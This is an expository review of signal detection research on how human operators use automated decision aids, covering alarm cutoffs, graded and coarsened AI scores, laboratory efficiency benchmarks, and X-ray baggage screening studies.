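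Probability matching also lowers the sensitivity of the pair. If an aid has d' = 2 and its cutoff at the midpoint, and signals and noise are equally common, 84% of its alarms are true. If an operator with no other evidence acts on a random 84% of the alarms and never acts without one, d'eff falls from 2.00 to 1.66.

Participants in Manzey and colleagues' experiments ignored far fewer alarms when they could check the raw data to see whether an alarm was true, even if checking took more effort. The benefit depended on how much other work they had. A collision warning that makes a driver look up can therefore be useful even if it is usually wrong, as long as looking takes little time and the driver is not too busy. A remote smoke detector needs a higher proportion of true alarms because its owner cannot see the room.

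### Telling users how the aid is set

Operators might use a lenient aid better if they knew it was lenient. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021) with 70 adults who searched sonar images of the seafloor for mines. In some blocks of trials, target recognition software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Navies usually set such software to a low cutoff because a missed mine can sink a ship.

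Half of the images contained a mine. The experimenters used two cutoffs for the aid, and at both its sensitivity was about 2 and it was right in 83% of cases. At the stricter cutoff, it gave false alarms on 12% of the empty images and missed 22% of the mines. At the more lenient one, it gave false alarms on 24% of the empty images and missed 10% of the mines. Every participant used the aid at both cutoffs. Before each aided block, the experimenters told only one of the two groups which cutoff the aid was using and what its false alarm rate was.

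This information did not improve sensitivity, and the aid did not improve it either once participants had practised. They were right on 84% of images in their second block without the aid, 81% with the stricter version and 82% with the more lenient one. Their sensitivity was significantly lower with the lenient version than in the second unaided block. If their evidence was independent of the aid's, people this accurate could have reached about 90% with either version by using the best contingent cutoffs.

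The information did affect bias. Without it, participants were more willing to report a mine when the aid was more lenient, and their overall cutoff fell from 1.12 to 1.01. In the informed group, it fell only from 1.12 to 1.09, which was not a statistically significant change. In theory, the cutoff should stay roughly steady. An ideal operator with d' = 2 would discount alarms from the lenient aid and give more weight to its silence, so the pair's overall cutoff would fall by only about 0.05.

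The informed participants also trusted the aid more, although neither group trusted one version significantly more than the other. Knocton and colleagues conclude that informing users may positively influence trust and reliance. However, greater trust did not lead to better decisions here, so it did not improve the pair's performance.

Because mines were common in the experiment, 87% of the stricter version's alarms were true, as were 79% of the lenient version's. If only one image in a hundred contained a mine, those figures would fall to about 6% and 4%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an honest description of the aid would stop crews from ignoring it at sea.

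### A strict alarm or several levels

Designers who fear that users will ignore a lenient alarm can raise its cutoff, or keep the cutoff low and add more alarm levels so that users can tell a weak alarm from a strong one.

*Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) reports evidence for the strict alarm. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant and decided which containers to repair while doing a second task. They could not inspect the containers themselves, so they relied entirely on an aid with d' = 1.7. Three in ten containers were faulty. With a lenient yes-or-no aid, 43% of alarms were true, compared with 69% for a strict yes-or-no aid.

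The strict aid led to the highest combined sensitivity and the fewest missed faults, although by itself it missed more faults than the others. Its users acted on essentially every alarm, while most users of the lenient aid acted on only some. An aid with four levels also gave higher sensitivity than the lenient yes-or-no aid, but one with three levels did not reliably do so. Most users of the four-level aid ignored its weakest warning and so treated the aid much like a stricter one.

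The payoffs favoured the strict aid because participants lost as many points for a missed fault as for an unnecessary repair. Under that scoring, when 43% of alarms are true, ignoring all of them is better than acting on all of them. The lenient cutoff was therefore wrong for this task, and people who disregarded its alarms were partly right. If the penalty for a miss had been ten times that for a false alarm, they should have acted on every alarm. Zirk and colleagues regard the four-level aid as a good compromise, and doubt that many developers would install an aid that misses more events, since the developers might be held responsible for those misses.

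Using several alert levels helps only if the cutoffs between them are well placed. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, gave students an aid with d' = 2 for finding abnormal shapes among simulated cells. One version always answered yes or no. Three others had two cutoffs, symmetrical about the midpoint, and gave no answer when the evidence fell between them. Wider spacing made the aid's answers more reliable but less frequent.

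| Distance between cutoffs | Aid gives an answer | Answers that are right | Best accuracy for an operator with d' = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (yes or no) | 100% of cases | 84% | 84.8% |
| 0.75 | 82% | 90% | 86.1% |
| 1.5 | 64% | 94% | 84.9% |
| 2.25 | 47% | 96% | 81.9% |

The last column is calculated for independent evidence and equally common signals and noise. A narrow neutral zone helps because it marks the cases where operators should rely on their own judgment. A wide one hides so much of the aid's evidence that the operator would do better with a plain yes or no. In the experiment, all four aids improved performance, but Swanson found no reliable difference between them. With only 23 people in each group, differences of one to four percentage points would have been hard to detect. Other comparisons of graded and yes-or-no cues have given mixed results.

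### Choosing the cut to suit the user's biases

Many AI systems produce a probability, and a designer can show the exact number or only which of a few categories it falls into. Showing only the category can only hurt an ideal user's decisions, but it may improve a biased user's. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose dividing the score at a point chosen to counteract the user's biases, without misrepresenting the score.

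For example, suppose a loan specialist has read a file and should approve the loan if an AI system puts the chance of repayment at 55% or more. The specialist distrusts the system and will approve only at 70%, so a displayed score of 60% leads to a wrong refusal. If the system instead reports only that the score is at least 55%, the specialist must judge all scores from 55% to 100% together. Their average may well reach 70%, in which case the specialist correctly approves the loan. The method works by grouping scores the user would misjudge with neighbouring scores the user would judge correctly.

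Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, if the designer knows what the user has concluded from the file, there is always a way to split the scores into two categories that gives a biased user better results than the full score. The proof assumes that users at least adjust their judgment in the right direction and treat a category as some average of the scores in it. When designers do not know what each user has concluded, as is normally the case, the best single cutoff is approximately the one that would be best if the AI system decided alone.

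This result appears to contradict the distributed signal detection model because Dreyfuss and Hoong's approximation is accurate only under certain conditions. One condition is that the users who follow the system's recommendation have seen roughly the same kind of evidence as everyone else. The overtaking example does not meet it, since drivers let the warning decide for 54% of safe gaps and 24% of dangerous ones. The aid's own best cutoff is therefore too lenient for the team. The two results agree when these shares are equal, as they are with even odds, equal costs and the cutoff at the midpoint.

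Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the method with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who reviewed simplified versions of real loan applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Some worked without AI, some saw the full score, and the others learned only whether the score was above a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%. According to the theory, 50% was the best cutoff, and the group given it was the most accurate. Its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than that of the full-score group and 6 points higher than that of the group without AI. It also decided about 7% faster than the full-score group. The other two cutoffs did worse, so the benefit depended on the choice of cutoff, not just on the simpler display.

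The specialists in this experiment had no useful information beyond what the AI system had used, so their best policy was to copy its verdict, which is easier when the verdict is a yes or no. The gain of 4 points closed 40% of the gap to ideal decisions, so letting the system decide alone would have added about 6 more points. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that such cases are becoming common as AI systems gain access to more data, but a firm may still need a person to make the final decision for legal reasons.

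When the operator does have independent evidence, hiding the score does more harm. If an operator with d' = 1 gives the score of an aid with d' = 2 only half the weight it deserves, their combined sensitivity is still 2.12, compared with 2.06 for perfect use of a yes-or-no report from the same aid. If the operator gives the score only a quarter of its proper weight, combined sensitivity drops to 1.79. A yes-or-no report could then help, but only if the operator trusted it more than the score behind it.

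In contrast, a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that grouping the AI's predictions into categories was no better than showing them in full. The online participants gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. Agarwal and colleagues recommend letting the AI decide the cases in which it is confident. Their coarsened display gave the average score for each category, while the loan specialists saw only which side of the cutoff the score was on. This may partly explain the conflicting results, as may the difference between professionals and online participants.

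The best cutoff can also vary from person to person. Using a statistical model of their participants' past decisions rather than a trial, Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that about 45% of the specialists would do better with a cutoff other than 50%, and that personal cutoffs would raise average accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points. In *Paternalistic Information Design*, Braghieri (2026) finds that coarsening can sometimes lead biased users to the best decisions without any loss, but that all such methods are limited because biases are hardest to correct in the decisions where accurate information is most valuable.

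## How people perform with an aid in laboratory experiments

Meyer and Kuchar's ideal operator knows how good the aid is and how sensitive he or she is, and moves both cutoffs by the right amount. Bartlett and McCarley measured how far people fall short of that standard in a series of experiments that began at Flinders University in Australia. Their volunteers did better with a good aid than without one, but worse than the aid would have done alone.

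### Sorting blue and orange dots

In the 2017 experiments, volunteers looked at squares filled with blue and orange dots and decided which colour was more common. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. A cover story described the images as samples of a fictional mineral, and the aid as a chemical test that was right 93% of the time.

The aid was simulated. On each trial, the computer drew a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1.5 if the image was mostly orange or −1.5 if it was mostly blue, which gave the aid a d' of 3. The aid reported "orange" for numbers above zero and "blue" for numbers below. Because the draw did not depend on how the image looked beyond its main colour, the aid's evidence was independent of the volunteer's. In the first and third experiments, the aid also showed the size of the number as a rating, for example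 "Orange 2.14", and volunteers learned that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the second experiment, they saw only the colour. Volunteers in the third experiment also gained five points for a right answer and lost five for a wrong one.

The three experiments had 40, 37 and 36 participants. Bartlett and McCarley excluded the five people whose unaided d' was below 0.5, which left 36 in each experiment. After practice, everyone judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, in an order that varied between people, and learned after each image whether they were right. In the table, "orange" counts as "signal".

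| Experiment | Aid's report | Hits and false alarms alone | Hits and false alarms with the aid | Average gain in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | colour and rating | 82%, 14% | 90%, 10% | 0.48 |
| 2 | colour only | 83%, 13% | 89%, 8% | 0.55 |
| 3 | colour and rating, with points | 82%, 14% | 90%, 10% | 0.58 |

People made about 155 errors per 1,000 images without the aid and just under 100 with it. They would have made only 67 if they had ignored the images and copied the aid.

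### Seven benchmarks

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven models of how two detectors might reach a joint answer. Each model predicts a combined d' from the aid's sensitivity and the volunteer's unaided performance, and has no free parameters.

Two of the models need a graded aid. Optimal weighting is the ideal use of independent graded evidence, with a d' of √(d'H² + d'A²). Uniform weighting gives both the same weight, so that d' is (d'H + d'A)/√2. (The archived manuscript omits the squares from the first formula and has a minus sign for a plus in its formula for the cutoff, so the formulas as printed do not reproduce its results.)

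The other five use only the aid's yes or no. The most efficient is the operator with the best contingent cutoffs. Under the "either answers yes" rule, the pair reports a signal unless both detectors answer "no signal". Under "better detector decides", the less sensitive one has no influence. The last two models settle disagreements at random. In the coin-flip model, each detector prevails half the time, so the pair's hit rate is the average of the two hit rates. In probability matching, the operator gives way to the aid as often as the aid is right, here in 93% of disagreements:

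hits = 0.93 × HA + 0.07 × HH

where HH is the operator's hit rate alone. False alarms follow the same pattern.

The predictions below are for an operator with d' = 2, close to the typical volunteer's. The last column gives the average error (predicted d' minus observed d') that Bartlett and McCarley reported across all three experiments. They calculated it person by person, so it does not match the predictions exactly.

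| Model | Predicted d' | Predicted minus observed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.61 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | 3.54 | 0.92 |
| Best contingent cutoffs | 3.27 | 0.69 |
| Either answers yes | 3.09 | 0.46 |
| Better detector decides | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | 2.91 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | 2.42 | −0.27 |

Volunteers did better than a coin flip but worse than the five most efficient models. Probability matching came closest to predicting their performance, and the data did not clearly distinguish the two.

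The table makes the "either answers yes" rule look better than it should. For an operator with d' = 2, the rule gives 98.9% hits but 21.5% false alarms, so the pair is right in 88.7% of cases, the same as with the coin flip. The two rules' d'eff values still differ by almost 0.7, because d'eff measures sensitivity separately from the cutoff, which the first rule places badly. The volunteers were right about 90% of the time, more often than under either rule.

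### Efficiency

Efficiency, the squared ratio of observed to best possible d' that Hays used for his student groups, puts results from different pairs on one scale. In the first experiment, the mean rates give

d' alone = z(0.82) − z(0.14) = 2.00

d' with the aid = z(0.90) − z(0.10) = 2.56

The aid showed all its evidence, so the best possible d' was √(2.00² + 3²), or 3.61. Efficiency was therefore 2.56²/3.61², about 50%. In the second experiment, the same steps give a d' of 2.08 alone and 2.63 with the aid. That aid reported only yes or no, and the best possible d' was about 3.30, so efficiency was 63%. People's aided d' was almost the same in both experiments, so efficiency was higher in the second mainly because the best possible d' was lower.

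In the first experiment, an efficiency of 50% meant that volunteers obtained about a third of the possible gain in d', from 2.00 to 3.61, because a volunteer who ignored the aid would already have had an efficiency of 31%. One who copied the aid would have had an efficiency of 69%.

Other tasks have given similar results. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people used a facial recognition system to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. People with the system consistently did worse than the system alone, and their results were closest to the predictions of the least efficient models. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports aided performance far below that in the more abstract tasks.

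### Cutoffs that move too little

The volunteers were almost certainly not using probability matching, although it predicted their sensitivity fairly well. A person using it accepts the aid's answer in 93% of disagreements and will appear to have cutoffs of −1.95 after "orange" and 1.95 after "blue". The coin flip gives apparent cutoffs of −0.80 and 0.80, and the ideal operator uses −1.32 and 1.32. The volunteers' cutoffs were about −0.6 and 0.6, so the aid influenced them less than any of these models predicts. Different strategies can produce the same d', so a match in sensitivity does not show which strategy people use.

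The leading explanation is that people use contingent cutoffs and move them in the right direction, but not far enough. Bartlett and McCarley fitted a version of Robinson and Sorkin's model that allowed any pair of cutoffs. The average estimates were −0.54 and 0.60, about half as far from the midpoint as these volunteers' best cutoffs of −1.19 and 1.19. Earlier experiments found the same tendency. People also adjust too little when signals become rarer or payoffs change, which researchers call "sluggish beta".

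People who shift their cutoffs too little overrule the aid too often. An ideal operator with d' = 2 would overrule this aid in about 35 of 1,000 cases, rightly in 25 and wrongly in 10. With the cutoffs that Bartlett and McCarley estimated, the same operator would overrule it in about 99 cases, wrongly in 54 of them. The extra interventions are wrong more often than right because they rest on weaker evidence.

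But the data were fitted equally well by a rival model, in which the operator forms a verdict alone and gives way to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however strong his or her own evidence is. On a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity, where lower is better, this model got 2,374, the contingent cutoff model 2,375, "better detector decides" 2,652 and "either answers yes" 4,120. The rival model fitted the data only if the share of disagreements in which people gave way was spread evenly from 0% to 100% across individuals. Bartlett and McCarley thought this implausible and preferred the cutoff model, in which they believed everyone made the same error of shifting their cutoffs too little. Their evidence was an interval around the group's average cutoffs, which shows that the average shift was too small but not that everyone's was.

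The small shifts also don't seem to account for the whole loss. An operator who kept a d' of 2 and used cutoffs of −0.54 and 0.60 would reach a combined d' of about 2.86, but the mean rates in the three experiments give about 2.6. Differences between individuals could explain some of this gap, because a person who uses the average cutoffs does better than the average of people whose cutoffs vary around them. The rest of the gap suggests that volunteers used their own evidence less when the aid was present, as they would if they sometimes let the aid decide regardless of what the image looked like.

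Later experiments support this suspicion. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people numerical readings and asked whether each came from a signal or a noise state. The average readings for the two states were further apart for some participants, which made their task easier. The researchers then compared three models: contingent cutoffs, outright deference on a share of trials, and a mixture in which the operator picks one of these two strategies at random on each trial. The mixture fitted best. If that model is right, operators shift their cutoffs too little on some trials and defer blindly to the aid on others.

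Another account describes the decision as it unfolds over time. In a study published by the Association for Psychological Science, 24 participants each made 2,400 judgments about whether two aircraft would come too close, either alone or with an aid that was 90% reliable. The model that closely fitted their choices assumes that evidence for each answer builds up until one answer has enough. In this model, advice slows the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer but adds none for the answer it recommends, so a person still has to look at the aircraft before deciding. This would help explain why people rarely just copy an excellent aid. An analyst who looked only at the final answers would see the slowing as a modest shift in the cutoffs.

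### Graded reports that nobody used

Seeing the aid's ratings did not measurably help volunteers. The average gain in d' was 0.48 with ratings in the first experiment and 0.55 without them in the second. Given the uncertainty in this comparison, ratings could have added up to about 0.27, which is less than the 0.34 an ideal operator would have gained from them.

When the aid gave a rating of 0.1, its answer had a 57% chance of being right, only slightly better than a guess. At 0.5 the chance was 82%, and at 1 it was 95%. Bartlett and McCarley had not told volunteers these probabilities, and volunteers could hardly have worked out the ideal weights after 50 practice trials. But they did not need exact weights, since uniform weighting would have given a d' of 3.54, almost as high as the best possible.

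Even simple rules would have worked, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest following the aid when its rating is high and overruling it otherwise. For example, a volunteer with d' = 2 could copy every answer with a rating of 0.5 or more and decide alone on the rest. Ratings below 0.5 come up on about 14% of images, where the aid is right 68% of the time and the volunteer 84%. This rule gives 95.6% right answers and a d' of 3.40, which is better than perfect use of a yes-or-no aid. Since almost nobody seems to have found such a rule, Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people avoided the effort of reading and remembering the rating.

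A clearer display did not help either. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) repeated the dot task, again with a 93% reliable aid. Across three experiments, the aid expressed the strength of its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal description, or words combined with a visual scale. Performance was similar in every format and matched some of the least efficient models. A likelihood ratio states the strength of the evidence directly, so difficulty understanding the raw values cannot fully explain why people used the aid inefficiently.

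In some experiments with other tasks, people did better with several levels of alarm, as users of Zirk and colleagues' four-level aid did. The levels in those experiments often indicated what to do or what to ignore, whereas users who see a number beside an answer must decide for themselves how to use it. This difference may explain the mixed findings, although no experiment in the Flinders series tested it.

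### Better aids and harder tasks

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020), people judged displays of dots, either unaided or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two more reliable aids improved their discrimination. Yet efficiency was close to the maximum with the least reliable aid and very low with the most reliable one.

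Much of this pattern comes from how the measure works. The table shows how an operator with d' = 2 would perform if he or she ignored each aid, or moved the cutoffs only half as far as he or she should.

| Aid is right | Best d'eff | Efficiency, ignoring the aid | Efficiency, half the best shift | Extra errors per 1,000, half the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.04 | 96% | 99% | 1 |
| 85% | 2.64 | 57% | 88% | 14 |
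| 96% | 3.66 | 30% | 79% | 18 |

With the worst aid, an operator who never looks at its report still has an efficiency of 96%, so high efficiency with that aid is not a sign of skill. Bartlett (2018) recognised this in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*: the best strategy with a nearly useless aid is to ignore it, so people who tend to ignore aids come close to the best strategy by default. The loss with good aids is real, however, because the same insufficient adjustment causes one extra error per 1,000 cases with the worst aid and 18 with the best.

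*Leaving money on the table* (online November 2025, in print June 2026) varied the difficulty of the task as well as the aid's reliability. Its 127 participants did a signal detection task with and without an aid, each at one level of difficulty and with one kind of aid. *Online Supplement 1* compares their performance with that of an operator who uses the best contingent cutoffs. Participants did worse than this operator in every condition, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The abstract describes the loss of accuracy as substantial but gives no figures.

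Task difficulty matters because the best cutoffs lie further from the midpoint when the operator's own d' is lower. With an aid of d' = 3, an operator with d' = 2 should use cutoffs of −1.32 and 1.32, while one with d' = 1 should use −2.64 and 2.64. If both move their cutoffs by 0.6, as the volunteers in the dot task did on average, the first operator reaches a d'eff of 2.89 and an efficiency of 78%. The second reaches only 1.97, with an efficiency of 43%, and would do far better by copying the aid. A person who always adjusts by about the same distance will therefore lose most of the benefit of a good aid when the task is hard and help is most needed. The 2025 study similarly concluded that people don't increase their dependence enough as the aid improves or the task becomes harder.

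*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* seems to contradict this, since it found higher efficiency when an aid helped with difficult tasks. But it compares people's performance with an aid to their performance without one, not to the best possible result for the pair. A hard task leaves more room for improvement, so an aid can help people more even if they use a smaller share of what it offers. The increase was also much less clear in the second experiment, which mixed reliable aids, unreliable aids and trials without an aid in random order.

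### Trust, self-confidence and feedback

An older explanation for poor use of aids is that people compare their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves and rely on whichever is greater. An overconfident person would then neglect even a very good aid. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this explanation and whether feedback could correct the error.

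Eighty students in Tel Aviv acted as quality inspectors, judging from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. Half of the products were. One second after each picture appeared, an aid recommended rejecting the product or letting it pass. The aid was right 90% of the time (d' = 2.6) for half of the students and 70% of the time (d' = 1.05) for the other half. The students' own d' was 1.79, between those of the two aids. Everyone received feedback during practice, but in the main blocks only half of each group learned after each decision whether it had been right.

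The best values in the table are calculated for independent evidence. A shift is the distance between a student's cutoff without the aid and their cutoff after one kind of recommendation.

| Aid | Feedback | Best shift | Shift after "sort out" | Shift after "pass" | d' with the aid | Best d'eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | yes | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.48 | 2.8 |
| Strong | no | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 2.8 |
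| Weak | yes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 2.0 |
| Weak | no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.60 | 2.0 |

With feedback, students who had the strong aid moved their cutoffs almost as far as they should have, and efficiency rose from about 50% to 77%, but student and aid together were still slightly less sensitive than the aid alone. Without feedback, students with the strong aid did not do significantly better than people working by themselves.

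With the weak aid, students did worse than they had alone, and feedback made no difference. The calculation suggests that they judged the products less well while the aid was on, since their results are what one would expect if their own d' had dropped from 1.79 to about 1.4. Their shifts were about the right size, at least with feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude instead that the students relied too much on an aid they should have ignored because it was less sensitive than they were. But if the evidence was independent, an ideal operator would have used this aid to raise d' from 1.79 to about 2.0.

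The experiment cannot show why this happened. Participants may have deferred to the aid at random on some trials, or paid less attention once they had an aid. They may also have been tired, because the aided block always came last and was more than three times as long as the unaided one. The Flinders experiments varied the order, which makes their comparison of aided and unaided performance more reliable.

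Neither trust nor self-confidence explained the results well. On a five-point scale, students rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.48 and their trust in the strong aid at 3.35, although the aid was much better than they were. They trusted the weak aid less, at 2.53, but it still influenced them. Confidence did not predict how students used the aid or how well they performed. Trust correlated with both, at about 0.3, but these correlations pool all 80 students. Students with the strong aid trusted it more and also performed better because the aid was better, which could produce a correlation even if trust had no effect. Feedback improved performance without increasing trust in the aid, which also counts against trust as the main cause.

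Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people see the task as teamwork and feel they should take some of a partner's advice, even when it is poor, and contribute something themselves, even when the partner is better. This fits both errors, but the experiment did not measure how the students saw their role.

Feedback alone is unlikely to make people use an aid efficiently. Every volunteer in the three dot experiments learned after each image whether their answer was right, and still used the aid inefficiently. Workplaces can seldom give that much feedback. A baggage screener, for example, may never find out about a weapon they missed.

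Wiczorek and Meyer also propose changing who decides. They suggest giving the task to whichever is more sensitive if the person and the aid use the same information in the same way. For a person and an aid that complement each other, they suggest training operators to recognise cases that are hard for the aid and easy for a person, or letting the aid decide alone when it is certain and call the operator only when it is not. In the dot task, an aid that decided every image with a rating of 0.5 or more would have left volunteers with one image in seven to judge, and the pair would have been right 95.6% of the time.

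## Baggage screening: how the operator's skill changes the gain

Baggage screeners differ widely in sensitivity, d'H. New recruits and experienced staff examine the same X-ray images, often with the same aid, which marks anything that looks like a weapon or an explosive. In theory, the aid should help both, but skilled operators less. The table gives the best possible d'eff for two operators whose sensitivities match those of the students and certified screeners in the experiment described next. The values assume that the operator's and the aid's evidence are independent, the aid's cutoff is at the midpoint, a target is as likely to be present as absent, and misses and false alarms are equally serious.

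| Aid's d' | Best d'eff, operator with d' = 1.15 | Gain | Best d'eff, operator with d' = 2.29 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.27 | 2.43 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 0.95 | 2.82 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 3.01 | 1.86 | 3.42 | 1.13 |

Skill roughly halves the gain but does not remove it. A screener who gets nothing from a good aid is therefore using it badly.

### Screeners and students with the same aid

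Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students who had never screened a bag. Everyone judged 265 grey-scale images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group had an aid that they could set to give no support, put a warning frame around the whole bag, or frame the suspicious item. Across the conditions with and without the aid, the average d' was 2.31 for screeners and 1.32 for students. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard deviations.

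| | d' without the aid | d' with the aid | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified screeners | 2.29 | 2.33 | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.26) |
| Students | 1.15 | 1.49 | 0.34 (0.12 to 0.56) |

The aid helped the students and had no detectable effect on the screeners. But with 15 people in each cell, the screeners could have gained as much as 0.26, which is more than an ideal operator of their skill could get from an aid with d' = 1. Three of the 15 screeners who had the aid kept it switched off throughout. The difference in gain between students and screeners just missed significance (p = 0.06), so the study only suggests that skill reduces the benefit.

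Nobody can calculate what share of the possible gain either group achieved, because the aid never missed a weapon and z(100%) is infinite, which leaves its d' unknown. Its errors were false alarms on harmless bags and miscues, in which it drew a frame around a harmless object in a bag that held a weapon elsewhere. Chavaillaz and colleagues counted both as failures when they put its reliability at 75%, but a miscue is still a correct "yes" to whether the bag holds a weapon. If the two kinds of failure were equally common, an operator who copied every verdict would have been right on 87.5% of bags. Judging by each group's average d' and cutoff with the aid, the screeners were right on about 87% of bags and the students on about 76%.

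The students wasted some of the aid's best information. They reported a weapon in 12% of the bags that the aid had passed, compared with 4% for the screeners who used it, and all of those reports were false alarms. The students could not have known in advance that these would be false alarms, because the experimenters had told them only that the aid sometimes failed.

The aid also lowered people's cutoffs, from 0.43 to 0.17 among screeners and from 0.63 to 0.30 among students, so both groups became more willing to report a weapon. The opposite claim in the paper's discussion does not fit its own figures. For the screeners, this shift alone would raise accuracy from about 85% to 87%, a benefit that d' does not measure.

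### Skill depends on the item

A screener can be an expert on one threat and close to a novice on another. A complete bomb has a detonator, a power source and wires, which screeners learn to recognise. A bare explosive has none of these and can look like a block of cheese. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested an explosives aid with screeners at two airports. Experienced screeners improved only on bare explosives, while those with less than a year in the job also improved on complete bombs. The two groups also differed in their familiarity with such aids, so experience may not fully explain the result.

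Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, found the same contrast among 122 screeners. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss centre that researches and trains screeners, gives the details. One aid detected 86% of explosives with 20% false alarms and another detected 60% with 5%, so both had a d' of about 1.9 but used different cutoffs. A third detected only 21% with 5% false alarms. Screeners found between 79% and 88% of the complete bombs whichever aid they had. The first two aids helped much more with bare explosives, but screeners with the first aid dismissed about half of its correct alarms on them.

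The most complete figures come from Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*. They hid bombs inside notebooks and other electronic devices, where the telltale parts are hard to see. Certified screeners used a simulator to search for these bombs and for hidden guns and knives. The aid had a 75% hit rate and a 9% false alarm rate (d' = 2.0), and the experimenters told the screeners these rates. One group saw the devices in separate trays and another saw them inside packed bags. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the rows above them.

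| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs reported after an alarm | 58% | 46% |
| Bombs reported after silence | 40% | 18% |
| Harmless items rejected after an alarm | 13% | 8% |
| Harmless items rejected after silence | 9% | 3% |
| Pair's hits and false alarms | 54%, 9% | 39%, 3% |
| d'eff | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The operator and aid together were much less sensitive than the aid alone. Some of the false alarms were probably for suspected guns or knives, which makes d'eff for bombs slightly too low, but this could not explain the whole gap.

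The screeners' rates imply that their own d' was about 1.3 after an alarm and about 1.0 after silence. These trained professionals were therefore no better at detecting hidden bombs than the students had been at detecting guns and knives. Because the aid was so much better than they were, their cutoffs after an alarm and after silence should have been almost 3 apart, but they were 0.3 apart for trays and 0.6 for bags. Gaps that small would suit experts, who would need the aid much less.

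Packing the devices into bags seems to have raised d'eff slightly, which is odd because it made the task harder. The equal-variance assumption behind d' may be responsible. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites evidence that a related measure, da, suits this work better. It allows signals to vary more than noise and, with the recommended slope of 0.6, gives false alarms less influence. By that measure the pair scores 1.1 with trays and 1.0 with bags. The screeners with packed bags had moved to a stricter cutoff, and part of that change appeared in d' as better discrimination.

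Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a second search, by hand or with a test for traces of explosive. If screeners treated the remaining bags as they did in the experiment, the hit rate would rise from 54% to 85% for trays and from 39% to 80% for packed bags. About eight more harmless items in every hundred would need a second search. d'eff would be about 2.0 for both.

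### Finding the item before judging it

In baggage screening, the operator has to find an item before judging it, whereas a dot display shows all the evidence at once. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports three experiments in which people looked for a knife in colour X-ray images, with or without a 93% reliable aid that gave its verdict as text. The experiments varied when the verdict appeared, how certain people were about the target, and how common knives were. None of these changes made much difference, and performance was always closest to the coin-flip model, well below the results in abstract tasks.

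Operators who flip a coin whenever they disagree with the aid have an accuracy halfway between their own unaided accuracy and the aid's, so this habit hurts an unskilled operator more. If targets are present half the time and cutoffs are unbiased, an operator with d' = 1.15 would be right 82% of the time with this aid, and one with d' = 2.29 would be right 90% of the time, but both would do better by copying the aid.

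People may have used the aid so poorly because the task required search. If the aid's text indicates a knife and the operator cannot find one, either the aid is wrong or the operator has overlooked the knife. Many people probably overestimate how strongly their own failure to find a knife suggests that the aid is wrong.

An aid that shows where to look can raise the screener's own sensitivity, d'H. Suppose a screener looks at the weapon in 70% of the bags that contain one, and then recognises it 93% of the time. The screener also rejects 7% of harmless bags and 7% of the bags in which the weapon goes unseen. The hit rate is 0.7 × 0.93 + 0.3 × 0.07, or 67%, and d'H is 1.9. If a frame around the weapon raises the share of weapons seen to 95%, the hit rate becomes 89% and d'H rises to 2.7. The increase comes from seeing more of the weapons, since the screener is no better at recognising them.

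This violates the assumption that the aid moves only the operator's cutoff. The mixture formula for d'eff still works, but it needs one value of d'H when there is an alarm and another when there is no alarm. *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (Liechty, 2019) distinguishes input aids, which help people gather information, from output aids, which help them decide. A frame with a verdict does both, so either kind of help could produce a gain in d'eff.

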